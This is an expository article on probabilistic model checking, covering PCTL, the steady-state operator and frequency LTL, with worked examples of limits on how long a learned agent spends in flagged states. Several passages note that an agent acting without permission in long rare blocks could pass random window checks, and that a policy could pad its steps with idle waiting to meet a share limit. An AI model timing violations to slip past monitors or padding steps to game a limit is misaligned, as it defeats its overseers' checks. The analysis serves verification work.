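# Probabilistic temporal logic limits on how much time a learned agent spends in flagged states

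## Agents, flagged states and the share of time spent in them

A long-run share limit caps the fraction of time a system may spend in states that its designer has flagged. The system acts step by step, and could be a robot, a program that schedules repairs or a trained software agent. For example, a limit may require an agent to spend at most 1% of its time in flagged states. The flag may stand for danger, an outage or acting without permission, and the mathematics is the same in each case.

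Such limits belong to probabilistic model checking, a method for computing how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a formal requirement. One of the opening examples in *Property specification*, a page of the manual for the model-checking program PRISM, requires the long-run probability that too few sensors are operational to be less than 1%. The manual's page on long-run behaviour has an example with a 5% limit on the long-run probability that a queue is more than three-quarters full.

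### States, labels and policies

A state is everything the model records about the situation at one step. States have labels, and a flagged state has one that the designer wants to be rare. A Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Parker (2011) works through a chain with four states in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a course of lectures at Oxford. From the start state, the chain always moves to "try". From "try", it moves to "succ" with probability 0.98, moves to "fail" with probability 0.01, and stays in "try" with probability 0.01. Both "succ" and "fail" lead back to the start state.

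A Markov decision process (MDP) adds an agent to a Markov chain, and the agent's action at each step selects the probabilities of the next state. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent on a map of nine states, one labelled "home", two "danger" and one "tool". The agent can try to move left, right, up or down, but it sometimes slips. If it chooses "right", it moves right with probability 0.8 and up or down with probability 0.1 each.

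A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and reward in an environment whose probabilities it is not given. After training, the designer can freeze the policy, combine it with a model of the environment and analyse the resulting chain. *COOL-MC* (2026) does this for learned policies that plan the maintenance of a network of bridges, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does it for a language model that picks the actions.

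A memoryless policy, as in that last title, depends only on the current state. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) explains that if a policy depends on everything that has happened so far, each state of the resulting chain has to be a whole history. There are infinitely many histories. A policy with a finite memory is still manageable, because one can treat each pair of world state and memory setting as a single state. An agent that acts on a long transcript of its own past is therefore harder to analyze than any of the small chains in this section.

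### What "share of time" means

The long-run share for a single run of the chain is the value that the fraction of flagged steps among the first n approaches as n grows without limit. Jonáš, Kučera and colleagues (2025) define the frequency of visits to a state in this way in *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents*. They require the stated frequency on almost every run, meaning on a set of runs with total probability 1.

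If a chain has finitely many states, each run eventually enters a recurrent class with probability 1. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain never leaves once inside, and within which it keeps returning to every state. What happens before the run enters the class does not affect the long-run shares. If the chain has only one recurrent class, almost all runs therefore spend the same long-run share of time in each state, and these shares form the steady-state distribution.

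To find it, one solves the balance equations. Write π(s) for the share of state s and P(s, t) for the probability of moving from s to t. For every state t,

π(t) = Σ π(s) · P(s, t), with the sum over all states s,

and all the shares add up to 1. The equations express that the chain enters a state as often as it leaves it. For the four-state chain above, Parker obtains about 33.6% for "try" and 0.34% for "fail". The exact share of "fail" is 1/298. If "fail" is the flagged state, the chain meets a 1% limit with room to spare.

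The definition by counting matters for chains whose state probabilities never converge. If a chain alternates strictly between two states, the probability of being in a given state switches between 0 and 1 at every step and has no limit, yet the chain spends half its time in each state. The balance equations also give one half for each state.

The balance equations stop working when there are several recurrent classes, because they then have infinitely many solutions. Velasquez and colleagues give a three-state example in which the chain moves once from the starting state, to one state with probability 0.6 or to another with probability 0.4, and then stays there forever. If the state reached with probability 0.6 is flagged, 60% of runs end up with a flagged share of 1 and the rest with a share of 0, and no run has a share near the average of 0.6. The standard fix, which Parker describes,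 is to solve the equations inside each recurrent class and weight each solution by the probability of reaching that class. This recovers the 0.6, but only as an average over runs.

### One formula in LTL and one in PCTL

Model checkers take requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the agent on the nine-state map, Velasquez and colleagues use the formula

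¬danger U tool

which one can read aloud as "the agent is not in danger until it has reached the tool". A run either satisfies this or does not. Alongside the formula they require that the agent spend at least 75% of its time at home, and their example policy achieves 76%. (The map makes this easier than it sounds: in a corner, an agent that pushes against the boundary stays in place with probability 0.9.) They have to state the 75% separately because LTL can express that something happens infinitely often, but a visit every ten steps and a visit at every step both count as infinitely often. Some extensions of LTL add a frequency operator for this purpose.

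Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts bounds on the probability that a temporal property holds. An example is

P≤0.01 ( F≤100 flagged )

or, in words, "the probability of entering a flagged state within 100 steps is at most 1%". The letter F stands for "eventually", here with a deadline. A formula of this kind is true or false at a given state of a Markov chain, and *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calls a policy feasible if the formula is true at the initial state of the chain that the policy produces. One can also ask for the probability itself instead of a yes or no, which *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) calls a PCTL query and uses to grade policies written by language models. If nobody has fixed a policy yet, the bound has to hold for every possible one, at least in the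 convention of PRISM's *The P operator*.

The 1% in this PCTL formula limits the probability that the agent visits a flagged state at all during a window of 100 steps. This is easy to confuse with a 1% limit on the share of time spent in flagged states. Two small agents show how much the two quantities can differ.

### Agents A and B

Each agent has two states, "normal" and "flagged", and a fixed policy, so each is a Markov chain. At each step, agent A moves from normal to flagged with probability 0.001 and from flagged to normal with probability 0.099. For agent B, these probabilities are 0.00001 and 0.00099.

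Write a for the probability of entering the flagged state, b for the probability of leaving it, and x for the long-run share of the flagged state. The normal state has the remaining share, 1 − x. In the long run the agent enters the flagged state as often as it leaves it, so

(1 − x) · a = x · b

and therefore

x = a / (a + b).

The share is 0.001 / 0.1 for agent A and 0.00001 / 0.001 for agent B, which is exactly 1% in both cases. The share depends only on the ratio of b to a, so it is the same for any agent that is 99 times as likely to leave the flagged state as to enter it.

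At each step in the flagged state, the agent leaves with probability b, independently of earlier steps. A flagged episode therefore lasts exactly k steps with probability (1 − b)^(k−1) · b, and its mean length is 1/b steps. A normal stretch ends with probability a at each step, so its mean length is 1/a steps.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of entering the flagged state, per step | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
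| Probability of leaving it, per step | 0.099 | 0.00099 |
| Long-run share of flagged steps | 1% | 1% |
| Mean length of a flagged episode | about 10 steps | about 1,010 steps |
| Mean normal stretch between episodes | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |

Agent A enters the flagged state fairly often but only briefly. Agent B stays out of it for a very long time, then remains in it for about a thousand steps. Both agents satisfy a limit of 1% on the long-run share of time spent in the flagged state.

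The two agents differ on the PCTL formula above. Starting from the normal state, agent A enters the flagged state within 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, and so violates the formula. For agent B the probability is about 0.1%, and the formula holds. Agent B is therefore safer over the first 100 steps, but the formula doesn't measure how long an agent stays in the flagged state once it enters.

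The agents also differ in how soon the 1% becomes a fair description of them. If an agent starts in the normal state, its probability of being in the flagged state after k steps is

0.01 · (1 − (1 − a − b)^k).

For agent A, the expression in the inner brackets is 0.9, and the probability reaches 0.96% after 30 steps. For agent B, the expression is 0.999, and the probability takes about 3,000 steps to reach 0.95%. This delay is called the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps a chain takes before its starting state stops mattering.

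The share formula is also useful to a designer who knows only bounds on a and b. McIver describes a system that is either working or broken. At each step, a working system keeps working with probability at least 2/3, and a broken one is repaired with probability at least 1/2. The broken share, a/(a + b), rises with the failure probability a and falls with the repair probability b, so it is largest when a is 1/3 and b is 1/2. That gives a broken share of 2/5, so the system works at least 3/5 of the time on average, which is McIver's figure.

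### Why a designer would allow any flagged time

An agent is allowed some time in flagged states because often no policy can satisfy a total ban. Agents A and B each have a single recurrent class that contains the flagged state, so both will enter that state infinitely often with probability 1, however small a is. If the environment can push an agent into a flagged state from anywhere, "never" is false for every policy, so it can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

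Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, argue that a designer who cannot rule out random failures can still require that they be rare. Their example also shows that a system may need to spend some time in an undesirable state. A network service answers queries but sometimes has to switch off for maintenance, when it accepts none, so they require correct handling at no less than 95% of the positions of a run. A share limit also suits errors from which the system recovers by itself, because the harm they do is mostly the time they take. The "fail" state in Parker's chain, for example, leads straight back to a new attempt.

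A limit on the share of time spent in a flagged state does not suit events that are intolerable even once. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives "collisions are never allowed" as a typical safety property, and a limit allowing collisions in 1% of all steps would not be an acceptable substitute. Whether a share limit is appropriate depends on whether the agent can recover from the flagged state and how much harm it does before then, so the designer has to settle both before choosing the number.

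### Six kinds of evidence

For agents A and B, the 1% follows from given probabilities. A designer with a real agent rarely has these, and researchers have supported claims about long-run shares in six ways. Mathematical proof establishes what holds for every model that satisfies certain assumptions. Where all of a model's probabilities are known, computation gives the share under a given policy or finds a policy that meets the limit. In a learning experiment, researchers train an agent under a limit and report how much flagged time it accumulated. A certificate is a function on states whose properties a machine can check and which together imply a guarantee about the whole system; it can be used for neural network policies. Sampling counts flagged steps in finite runs and needs no access to the inside of the agent. Monitoring counts flagged steps while an agent is in use, and requires a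 person or a system to recognise which steps should be flagged.

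## Logics that can state a long-run share of time

All six kinds of evidence need an exact statement of the limit they support, and neither LTL nor PCTL can state a limit on a share of time. De Alfaro (1998) argued in *How to Specify and Verify the Long-Run Average Behavior of Probabilistic Systems* that the specification methods then available could not express long-run averages, such as a system's throughput, average response time and mean time between failures. McIver likewise points out that probabilistic temporal logic cannot express that a system works at least 3/5 of the time on average.

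Two-state agents like A and B show a limitation of PCTL. Such an agent is defined by the probability a of entering the flagged state and the probability b of leaving it. A PCTL formula compares the probability of some event, such as "flagged within k steps", with a fixed threshold. From the normal state, that probability is 1 − (1 − a)^k, which depends only on a. From the flagged state, the probability of returning to normal within k steps depends only on b. A PCTL formula can therefore combine finitely many separate bounds on a and on b. But the 1% limit requires a / (a + b) ≤ 0.01, or b ≥ 99a, and no finite combination of separate bounds is equivalent to this condition. A designer could instead use bounds that guarantee the limit, such as a ≤ 0.001 and b ≥ 0.099, but these accept agent A and reject agent B, although B's share is also 1%.

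### De Alfaro's experiments

De Alfaro's remedy was the "experiment", a labelled graph that describes a pattern of behaviour. His example is a request for a resource, followed by either a grant or a rejection. The system performs the experiment infinitely often, and a formula can bound the long-run average of its outcome or duration. If a grant has outcome 1 and a rejection has outcome 0, the average outcome is the fraction of requests granted. The average duration is the mean time from request to answer.

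An average over experiments can be very different from an average over steps. If an agent makes one request every 100 steps and, after half of its requests, acts for one step without waiting for permission, its flagged share is 0.5%, but it misbehaves on 50% of its requests. If an experiment instead begins when an agent enters the flagged state and ends when it leaves, the average duration is about 10 steps for agent A and 1,010 for agent B, so a limit of 20 steps on this average would admit A and exclude B.

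De Alfaro also gave model-checking algorithms for finite systems that contain both random events and open choices. He wanted engineers to be able to analyse early designs that they have not fully specified.

### The steady-state operator S

Continuous stochastic logic (CSL), a relative of PCTL for systems in continuous time, has a simpler device called the steady-state operator, S. In PRISM, a property of the form

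S bound ( prop )

is true in a state s if the long-run probability of being in a state that satisfies prop, starting from s, meets the bound. The 1% limit becomes

S≤0.01 ( flagged ).

One can also write S=? in place of the bound, and PRISM then returns the probability itself.

The value of S is the average of the flagged shares inside the recurrent classes, weighted by the probability of reaching each class, as in the previous section. Suppose a new agent begins in a setup state. At each step it stays there with probability 0.5, moves to a careful routine with probability 0.45, or moves to a careless routine with probability 0.05. It never leaves either routine. The careful routine is agent A, with a flagged share of 1%. In the careless routine, the agent enters the flagged state with probability 0.01 and leaves it with probability 0.09, which gives a flagged share of 10%.

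Write h for the probability of reaching the careful routine from setup. The agent either moves there at the next step or stays in setup and faces the same odds again, so

h = 0.45 + 0.5 · h,

and h is 0.9. In a larger chain there is one such equation for each state outside the recurrent classes. The value of S in the setup state is then

0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.10 = 0.019.

The property S≤0.02(flagged) is therefore true in the setup state, even though one run in ten has a flagged share of 10%. The property is false in every state of the careless routine, because the value of S depends on where the chain starts.

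S can appear inside other operators. For example, PRISM's manual includes a query for the probability that a system takes more than two hours to reach a state from which the long-run probability that at least five servers are operational is above 0.9. PRISM supports S only for discrete- and continuous-time Markov chains, so the designer has to fix an MDP's policy before using S.

For a deployment of known length, PRISM has a different operator, which gives the expected total reward over the first t steps. If each flagged step has a reward of 1, this total is the expected number of flagged steps. Over the first 1,000 steps, starting from the normal state, agent A is expected to spend 9.9 steps in flagged states and agent B 3.7. Multiplying the long-run share of 1% by 1,000 steps would give 10 for both.

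### Frequency LTL

S averages over all runs from a state. Frequency LTL, the logic of Forejt and Krčál, instead places the limit on each single run. It adds one frequency operator to LTL, written G^p. A run satisfies G^p φ if and only if

lim inf (n→∞) (1/n) · |{ i < n : the run from position i onwards satisfies φ }| ≥ p.

The expression after "lim inf" is the fraction of the first n positions at which φ holds. As n grows, this fraction may converge, or it may keep rising and falling without settling. The limit inferior (lim inf) is the lowest value that the fraction keeps returning to, or coming arbitrarily close to, as n grows. If the fraction converges, the limit inferior equals the limit.

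G^p sets a minimum, so a designer who wants a maximum has to apply it to the opposite property. A limit of 1% on flagged time is

G^0.99 ¬flagged.

Writing ¬G^p flagged instead gives a weaker requirement. Suppose a run alternates between normal and flagged stretches, each ten times as long as the one before. The flagged share of the run so far swings between about 9% and 91% and never settles. If the limit is 50%, G^0.5 ¬flagged is correctly false on this run, but ¬G^0.5 flagged is true because the flagged share keeps returning to 9%. Such runs have probability 0 in a finite Markov chain, but a policy with unlimited memory can produce them.

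The formula inside G^p can itself describe behaviour over time. For their network service, Forejt and Krčál write

GF maintenance ∧ G^0.95 (query → X response).

This formula requires that maintenance take place infinitely often and that, at 95% or more of all steps, a query gets a response at the next step. A step without a query counts as satisfied, so the 95% is a share of steps, not of queries. If queries arrive at half of all steps, the service can leave 10% of them unanswered and still satisfy the formula. Bounding the share of queries that get a response requires something like de Alfaro's experiments.

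### The algorithm for Markov chains

Forejt and Krčál's algorithm computes the probability that a run of a Markov chain satisfies a frequency LTL formula. It removes the frequency operators one at a time until only ordinary LTL is left.

1. Solve the balance equations inside each recurrent class. This gives the long-run share x(t) of each state t within its class.
2. Pick a subformula G^p φ in which φ contains no frequency operator. For every state t in a recurrent class, use an ordinary LTL model checker to compute the probability that a run from t satisfies φ.
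3. In each recurrent class, multiply each state's share by its probability from step 2 and add up the products. If the sum is at least p, give every state in the class a fresh label, α.
4. Replace G^p φ by F α, which means "the run eventually reaches a state labelled α". Repeat from step 2 while any frequency operators remain, then use the LTL model checker to compute the probability of the final formula from the initial state.

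Parker's four-state chain from the previous section can serve as an example. Let φ be ¬fail U succ, which holds at a position if the first outcome at or after that position is a success. From "try", the chain eventually moves to "succ" or "fail" with odds of 98 to 1, so φ has probability 98/99. The probability is the same from the start state, which always leads to "try".

| State | Long-run share | Probability of φ from there | Product |
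|---|---|---|---|
| start | 33.22% | 98.99% | 32.89% |
| try | 33.56% | 98.99% | 33.22% |
| succ | 32.89% | 100% | 32.89% |
| fail | 0.34% | 0% | 0% |

The products add up to 98/99, or about 98.99%. For p = 0.98, the class passes the test, all four states get the label α, and G^0.98 φ has probability 1. For p = 0.99, the class fails the test, and G^0.99 φ has probability 0.

The chain spends 0.34% of its time in "fail", but φ is false at 1.01% of positions. This is because φ is false at every step of an attempt that ends in failure, and an attempt lasts about three steps on average. The share of time an agent spends heading for a failure therefore differs from the share it spends in the failure state, and a designer may want to limit either one.

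The operator S can't express this average, even with a P formula inside it. Forejt and Krčál point out that logics with a steady-state operator evaluate every temporal subformula at states. For example, the property P≥0.98 ( ¬fail U succ ) is true in "start", "try" and "succ", so the long-run probability of being in a state that satisfies it is 99.66%. With a threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.98, only "succ" satisfies the property, and the probability drops to 32.89%. Frequency LTL evaluates the inner formula on the run itself, so it uses no threshold at individual states.

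The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the chain and doubly exponential in the size of the formula, the same as for ordinary LTL. Because a formula such as G^0.99 ¬flagged is so short, the running time usually depends mainly on the size of the chain. For MDPs, Forejt and Krčál solve only a restricted case in which every frequency bound is 1.

### Why the proof needs a law for correlated events

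Step 3 relies on the claim that, on almost every run that enters a recurrent class, the fraction of positions satisfying φ converges to the weighted sum. The law of large numbers for independent trials, by which the average of many trials approaches its expected value, does not directly apply, because whether φ holds at one position is not independent of whether it holds at another. In Parker's chain, either all the steps of an attempt satisfy φ or none do. Forejt and Krčál give the example of the formula F α. If it holds at some position, then α comes later, so it also holds at every earlier position.

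The ergodic theorem for Markov chains doesn't apply directly either, because it covers averages of quantities that depend on the current state, and φ can depend on the whole future of the run.

Forejt and Krčál therefore use a law of large numbers for correlated events. Let Y₀, Y₁, Y₂ and so on be random variables that are each 0 or 1 and have the same mean μ. Suppose there are numbers r and c between 0 and 1 such that, for all i and j,

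E[(Yᵢ − μ)(Yⱼ − μ)] ≤ r^⌊c·|i − j|⌋.

Then the average of the first n variables converges to μ with probability 1. The left-hand side is the covariance, which measures how strongly the two variables move together. The condition allows nearby events to be strongly correlated as long as the correlation fades exponentially with distance.

The proof applies this to successive visits to a fixed state t. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the run from the i-th visit onwards satisfies φ, and 0 otherwise. The Yᵢ all have the same mean, the probability of φ from t. It remains to show that their correlation fades.

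An LTL formula can be turned into an automaton that reads the run step by step. One can combine this automaton with the chain into a larger chain, whose states are pairs of a chain state and an automaton state. Once the larger chain enters one of its recurrent classes, the truth of φ is settled, up to events of probability 0. Suppose the larger chain has M states and its smallest nonzero transition probability is q. From any state, some path of at most M steps leads into a recurrent class, and the chain follows that path with probability at least q^M. The probability that φ is still unsettled after k steps is therefore at most

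(1 − q^M)^⌊k/M⌋,

which shrinks exponentially in k. If φ is settled for the i-th visit before the j-th visit takes place, what happens from the j-th visit onwards has no bearing on it. The correlation between the two visits is thus no larger than the probability that φ is still unsettled, and the condition holds. Combining the averages for all states t, weighted by their shares, gives the sum in step 3.

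### Frequency "until" and undecidability

Earlier frequency logics had a stronger operator, a frequency version of "until". As Baier, Bertrand and colleagues describe it in *Long-run Satisfaction of Path Properties*, a U^q b requires that b hold at some point and that a hold at a fraction q or more of the positions before that point. This operator makes model checking undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every system and formula. Forejt and Krčál attribute the undecidability to counters and note that it carries over easily to probabilistic systems.

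When q = 1/2, formulas can encode a counter. The formula a U^(1/2) b holds if, before some position where b is true, there are at least as many positions with a as without it. A counter can track this by starting at 0, going up by 1 at each position with a and going down by 1 at each position without it. The formula then requires the counter to be at least 0 at some position where b is true. The same formula with ¬a in place of a requires it to be at most 0. If b marks a single position, the two formulas together hold exactly when the counter is 0 there. A machine that can raise, lower and test two counters can carry out any computation. No algorithm can therefore decide all such formulas, because it could then decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which Turing proved impossible.

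G^p avoids this because it depends only on a limit. Adding any finite number of flagged steps leaves the limit unchanged, so G^p cannot be used to test whether two counts are equal.

G^p doesn't constrain any finite stretch of a run. A logic can count flagged steps over a finite stretch and still be analyzed if the length is fixed in advance, because the count then has a maximum. For a deployment of 10,000 steps, each pair of an agent's state and its flagged count so far can be treated as a single state. A two-state agent then gives about 20,000 pairs, which is few enough to compute the exact probability that it spends more than 100 steps in flagged states. Analysis becomes difficult when the logic places no bound on the length. Forejt and Krčál mention a logic for frequencies on finite intervals that came with an analysis algorithm only for a bounded fragment.

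### The long-run probability of a path property

Baier and colleagues study the weighted sum from step 3 in its own right and call it the long-run probability of a property. This is the probability that the property holds from a position far along the run, averaged over positions. In Parker's chain, the long-run probability of ¬fail U succ is 98/99. Baier and colleagues suggest long-run probability as a refined measure of availability, the proportion of time a system works normally after its start-up phase.

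On a chain with a single recurrent class, G^q φ has probability 0 or 1, while the long-run probability can be any number in between. Baier and colleagues state that, for "until" properties, G^q (a U b) has probability 1 exactly when the long-run probability of a U b is at least q. If there are several recurrent classes, the long-run probability averages over them, as S does.

When an agent has choices to make, maximising the probability that a property holds from each state may not maximise the property's long-run probability. Baier and colleagues show this with an MDP that can be read as a service with three labels: a for a pending request, b for an answered one, and c for time without service. The property is a U b, and the service has a choice only while a request is pending.

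- Action α leads to b, to c or back to a, with probability 1/3 each. From b or c, the service returns to a.
- Action β always leads to b, but is followed by a stay in c that lasts k steps on average.

If the service always picks α, a pending request is answered with probability 1/2, and the long-run probability of a U b is also 1/2. If it always picks β, every pending request is answered, but the long-run probability is only 2/(k + 2) because the service spends so much time in c. For k = 8 that is 20%, so β is better than α for the pending request but worse in the long run.

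A policy that counts can do better than both. Take k = 2, where each action alone gives 1/2. Suppose the service picks α when a request first becomes pending, and β if the request is still pending at the next step. There are three equally likely cases, and in each the service eventually returns to a:

- The request gets an answer at once. The property holds at both of the 2 steps.
- The request fails at once. The property holds at neither of the 2 steps.
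- The request stays pending, and β then answers it. The property holds at 3 steps out of an average of 5.

On average, it holds at 5 steps out of 9, or about 56%. The longer a request has been pending, the more past positions an answer makes it hold at, and the more it is worth giving up to guarantee an answer.

The problem is hard because the "reward" of a state is the probability that the property holds from there, which depends on the policy's later choices, whereas an ordinary average-reward problem gives each state a fixed reward. Baier and colleagues show that a policy can be optimal with only a bounded counter as memory. Their algorithm for "until" properties takes exponential time, and deciding whether some policy reaches a given threshold is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. For simpler properties, such as "eventually flagged" or "never flagged", memoryless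 policies suffice and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

### Expectation bounds and satisfaction bounds

Suppose agent C has a 0.01 probability of entering a flagged state and staying there forever, and is otherwise never flagged. Its expected long-run share is 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0 = 1%, so S≤0.01 ( flagged ) is true in its starting state. But each run's own long-run share is either 0% or 100%. If a company runs many independent copies, about one in a hundred ends up permanently flagged.

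An expectation bound limits the long-run share averaged over all possible runs. A satisfaction bound requires that, with at least a given probability, a single run keep its own long-run share within the limit. S states an expectation bound, while frequency LTL inside a P operator states a satisfaction bound, such as

P≥0.999 ( G^0.99 ¬flagged ).

For agent C, the algorithm for frequency LTL labels the class that is never flagged and leaves the other unlabelled. Agent C reaches the labelled class with probability 0.99, so it violates this bound. It would meet the bound if the designer required a probability of only 0.99.

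Let agent D be an agent with a single recurrent class and a flagged share of 1.1%.

| | Expected share | Probability that a run's share is at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 1 |
| Agent C | 1% | 0.99 |
| Agent D | 1.1% | 0 |

Agent C meets an expectation bound of 1% and agent D does not, although D never stays flagged for good. The same is true of a satisfaction bound that requires a share of at most 1% with probability at least 0.99. If the required probability is raised to 0.999, only agent A meets the bound. When a chain has one recurrent class, as for agents A and D, almost every run spends the same long-run share of time in flagged states, so the expectation and satisfaction bounds agree.

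Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2014), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives*, use a file-hosting service to explain the difference between expectation and satisfaction. A user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second. The average is 416 kB per second, which no user gets. The administrator may care about this average, while a single user cares about the chance of a fast connection. On their account, expectation suits the average behaviour of many instances of a system, and satisfaction suits particular executions.

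The same reasoning applies to flagged states. If each flagged step is a small clerical error that costs the same to fix whichever copy made it, the average determines the total cost. If the flag means that a copy is acting without permission, one copy that does so permanently is probably much worse than a hundred copies that each do so 1% of the time, so the designer needs a satisfaction bound.

Each kind of bound still implies a bound of the other kind. By Markov's inequality, if the expected share is at most 1%, the probability that a run's share reaches s is at most 0.01/s. At most 2% of runs can then be flagged half the time or more, and at most 1% can be flagged all the time, a limit that agent C reaches. Conversely, if at least 99.9% of runs have a share of at most 1%, the expected share is at most 0.999 · 0.01 + 0.001 · 1, or about 1.1%, even if the remaining runs are always flagged.

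Reading agent C as "one copy in a hundred" also assumes that the copies fail independently. If a common cause, such as a faulty update that reaches every copy, determines whether they fail, then with probability 0.99 no copy is ever flagged, and with probability 0.01 all of them are flagged permanently. Each copy still has an expected flagged share of 1% and a 1% probability of breaking the limit, so neither bound on a single agent distinguishes this case from independent failures. To rule it out, the designer has to model the copies as one system and put a limit on that system.

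## What a long-run limit leaves unrestricted

Expectation and satisfaction bounds both concern the share of time in flagged states that a run approaches as it goes on forever. A real agent runs for a finite number of steps, its deployment horizon, before someone stops, replaces or changes it. Neither kind of bound alone restricts what the agent does in that time.

### No finite record can break the limit

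Let F(n) be the number of flagged steps among the first n steps of a run. Now change the first m steps in any way, and let F′(n) be the new count. The two counts differ by at most m, so

|F′(n)/n − F(n)/n| ≤ m/n.

As n grows and m stays fixed, m/n goes to 0, so the two runs have the same long-run share. If the share never settles, its lower and upper limiting values are the same in both. Every limit on the long-run share is therefore prefix-independent, meaning that changing a finite opening of a run never changes whether the run satisfies the limit.

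An agent could be flagged at every one of its first million steps and still meet a 1% limit, as long as its share of flagged steps is low enough afterwards. Similarly, a million steps without a flag don't show that an agent meets the limit. Such records are still evidence, because they help estimate how likely the agent is to enter and leave the flagged state. But any conclusion about the long run depends on a model of the agent, since the record alone is compatible with every long-run share from 0 to 100%.

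Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, sort properties of Markov chains by whether finite evidence can refute them. They unfold a chain into a tree of its possible paths, with a probability on each branch. For a safety property, every tree that violates it has a finite-depth part that no continuation can repair. For a liveness property, every finite-depth tree has some continuation that satisfies it. They prove that safety properties have only finite counterexamples and that liveness properties have no finite ones.

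Under these definitions, a 1% limit on flagged time is a liveness property, even though it sounds like a safety rule. Every branch of any finite-depth tree can be continued with unflagged steps forever, which makes the long-run share of flagged time 0 on every run.

A run can meet a long-run limit of 0% and still be flagged infinitely often. For example, a run flagged at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, is flagged 20 times in the first million steps. After n steps the count is at most 1 + log₂ n, so the flagged share of steps tends to 0 as n grows. The run therefore satisfies G^1 ¬flagged, the strictest limit that can be written in frequency LTL.

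An agent with finitely many states and a finite memory produces such a run with probability 0, because it spends a positive share of its time in any state it keeps returning to. A policy with unlimited memory can be designed to produce one. In Forejt and Krčál's example, a network service can perform maintenance infinitely often and still handle queries correctly with frequency 1, but only if the maintenance becomes increasingly rare. They also warn that a policy can satisfy a frequency formula and still behave "insensibly", as long as the odd behaviour has zero frequency in the limit.

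### Short bursts and long blocks

Over a million steps, a long-run share of 1% allows agents A and B about 10,000 flagged steps each, which they spread very differently.

| Over a million steps, starting from normal | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flagged steps | about 10,000 | about 9,990 |
| Expected number of flagged episodes | about 990 | about 10 |
| Standard deviation of the number of flagged steps | about 430 | about 4,400 |
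| Windows of 1,000 steps with no flagged step | 36% | 98% |
| Average flagged share in the remaining windows | 1.6% | 50% |

If each step of a million-step deployment were flagged independently with probability 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of flagged steps would be about 100. In a two-state agent, the variance is larger by a factor of about (2 − a − b)/(a + b), which is 19 for agent A and 1,999 for agent B. Agent B could therefore easily have 6,000 or 14,000 flagged steps.

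The difference matters if harm builds up during an episode. An agent that acts without permission for ten steps may do little before it returns to normal, but a thousand such steps in a row may be enough to finish an unauthorised task. An operator who checks one random 1,000-step window from agent B will most likely find nothing wrong.

A long-run limit sets no maximum on the length of a flagged block, because dividing a and b by the same number leaves the share unchanged. With a = 10⁻¹¹ and b = 99 · 10⁻¹¹, the share is still 1%, but a flagged block lasts about a billion steps on average. If this agent starts in the flagged state, it stays there throughout a million-step deployment with probability 99.9%. The designer also needs to know the starting state and the mixing time to turn a long-run limit into a statement about a deployment.

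### Severity and the choice of denominator

Even if every flag is correct, a long-run share treats all flagged steps alike. Reading one file without permission counts as much as deleting every backup. A designer can change this by giving each state s a cost c(s) and limiting the average cost per step,

Σ π(s) · c(s), with the sum over all states s.

Suppose an unauthorised read has a weight of 1, a deletion has a weight of 1,000, and the limit on average weight per step is 0.01. An agent that only reads may do so in 1% of its steps. An agent that only deletes may do so once per 100,000 steps on average. An agent can also trade one for the other, since giving up 1,000 reads makes room for one more deletion. If the designer doesn't want this, each kind of flag needs its own limit.

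Weighted costs also assume that harm adds up one step at a time. If the thousandth step of a block does more damage than the first, the state has to record how long the block has lasted so the cost can rise with it.

The share also depends on how many unflagged steps the agent takes. An agent that is flagged once in every 50 steps has a share of 2%. If it waits 50 steps after every 50 steps of work, its share falls to 1%, although it misbehaves just as often per piece of work. Training under a share limit could well produce such a policy if waiting reduces reward only slightly. De Alfaro's experiments avoid this problem because they average over requests instead of steps.

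### Avoidance bounds

An avoidance bound limits the probability of ever entering a flagged state, either over a fixed number of steps or forever. For an agent that starts in the normal state and enters the flagged state with probability a at each step, a 1% bound over a million steps requires

1 − (1 − a)^1,000,000 ≤ 0.01,

so a can be at most about 0.00000001. Agent A's entry probability is 100,000 times too high and agent B's is 1,000 times too high. Over an unlimited horizon, no positive a meets the bound.

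This kind of requirement can fail in finite time. If the probability of a visit exceeds 1%, some finite set of finite paths has a total probability above 1%, and that set is a counterexample. A single observed visit is not a counterexample, because the bound allows a few. Katoen and colleagues show that it matters whether the inequality is strict. For example, a chain might stay where it is with probability 0.2 at each step, and otherwise move to a flagged or a harmless state with equal probability. It eventually reaches the flagged state with probability exactly 0.5, but the probability of having reached it after any finite number of steps is below 0.5. The chain therefore violates the requirement "less than 0.5", but no finite set of finite paths shows the violation. If the requirement is "at most 0.5", every violation shows up within a finite number of steps.

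An avoidance bound also has a gap, because it concerns only the first visit to a flagged state. An agent with a = 0.00000001 and b = 0 meets the million-step bound, but it never leaves the flagged state once it enters, so its long-run share of time there is 100%.

A bound on the probability of ever being flagged, over an unlimited horizon, also limits the expected share of time spent in flagged states. Runs that are never flagged contribute 0 to the average and all others contribute at most 1, so if the probability is 1%, the expected share is at most 1%. A limit on the share does not limit the probability in the same way, since agent A has a share of 1% but is certain to be flagged at some point.

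### Making flagged states inescapable

If an agent cannot leave the flagged states once it enters them, each run's long-run share of time in those states is either 0 or 1, as with agent C, because the finite number of steps before the first visit does not affect that share. The average share over runs therefore equals the probability of ever being flagged.

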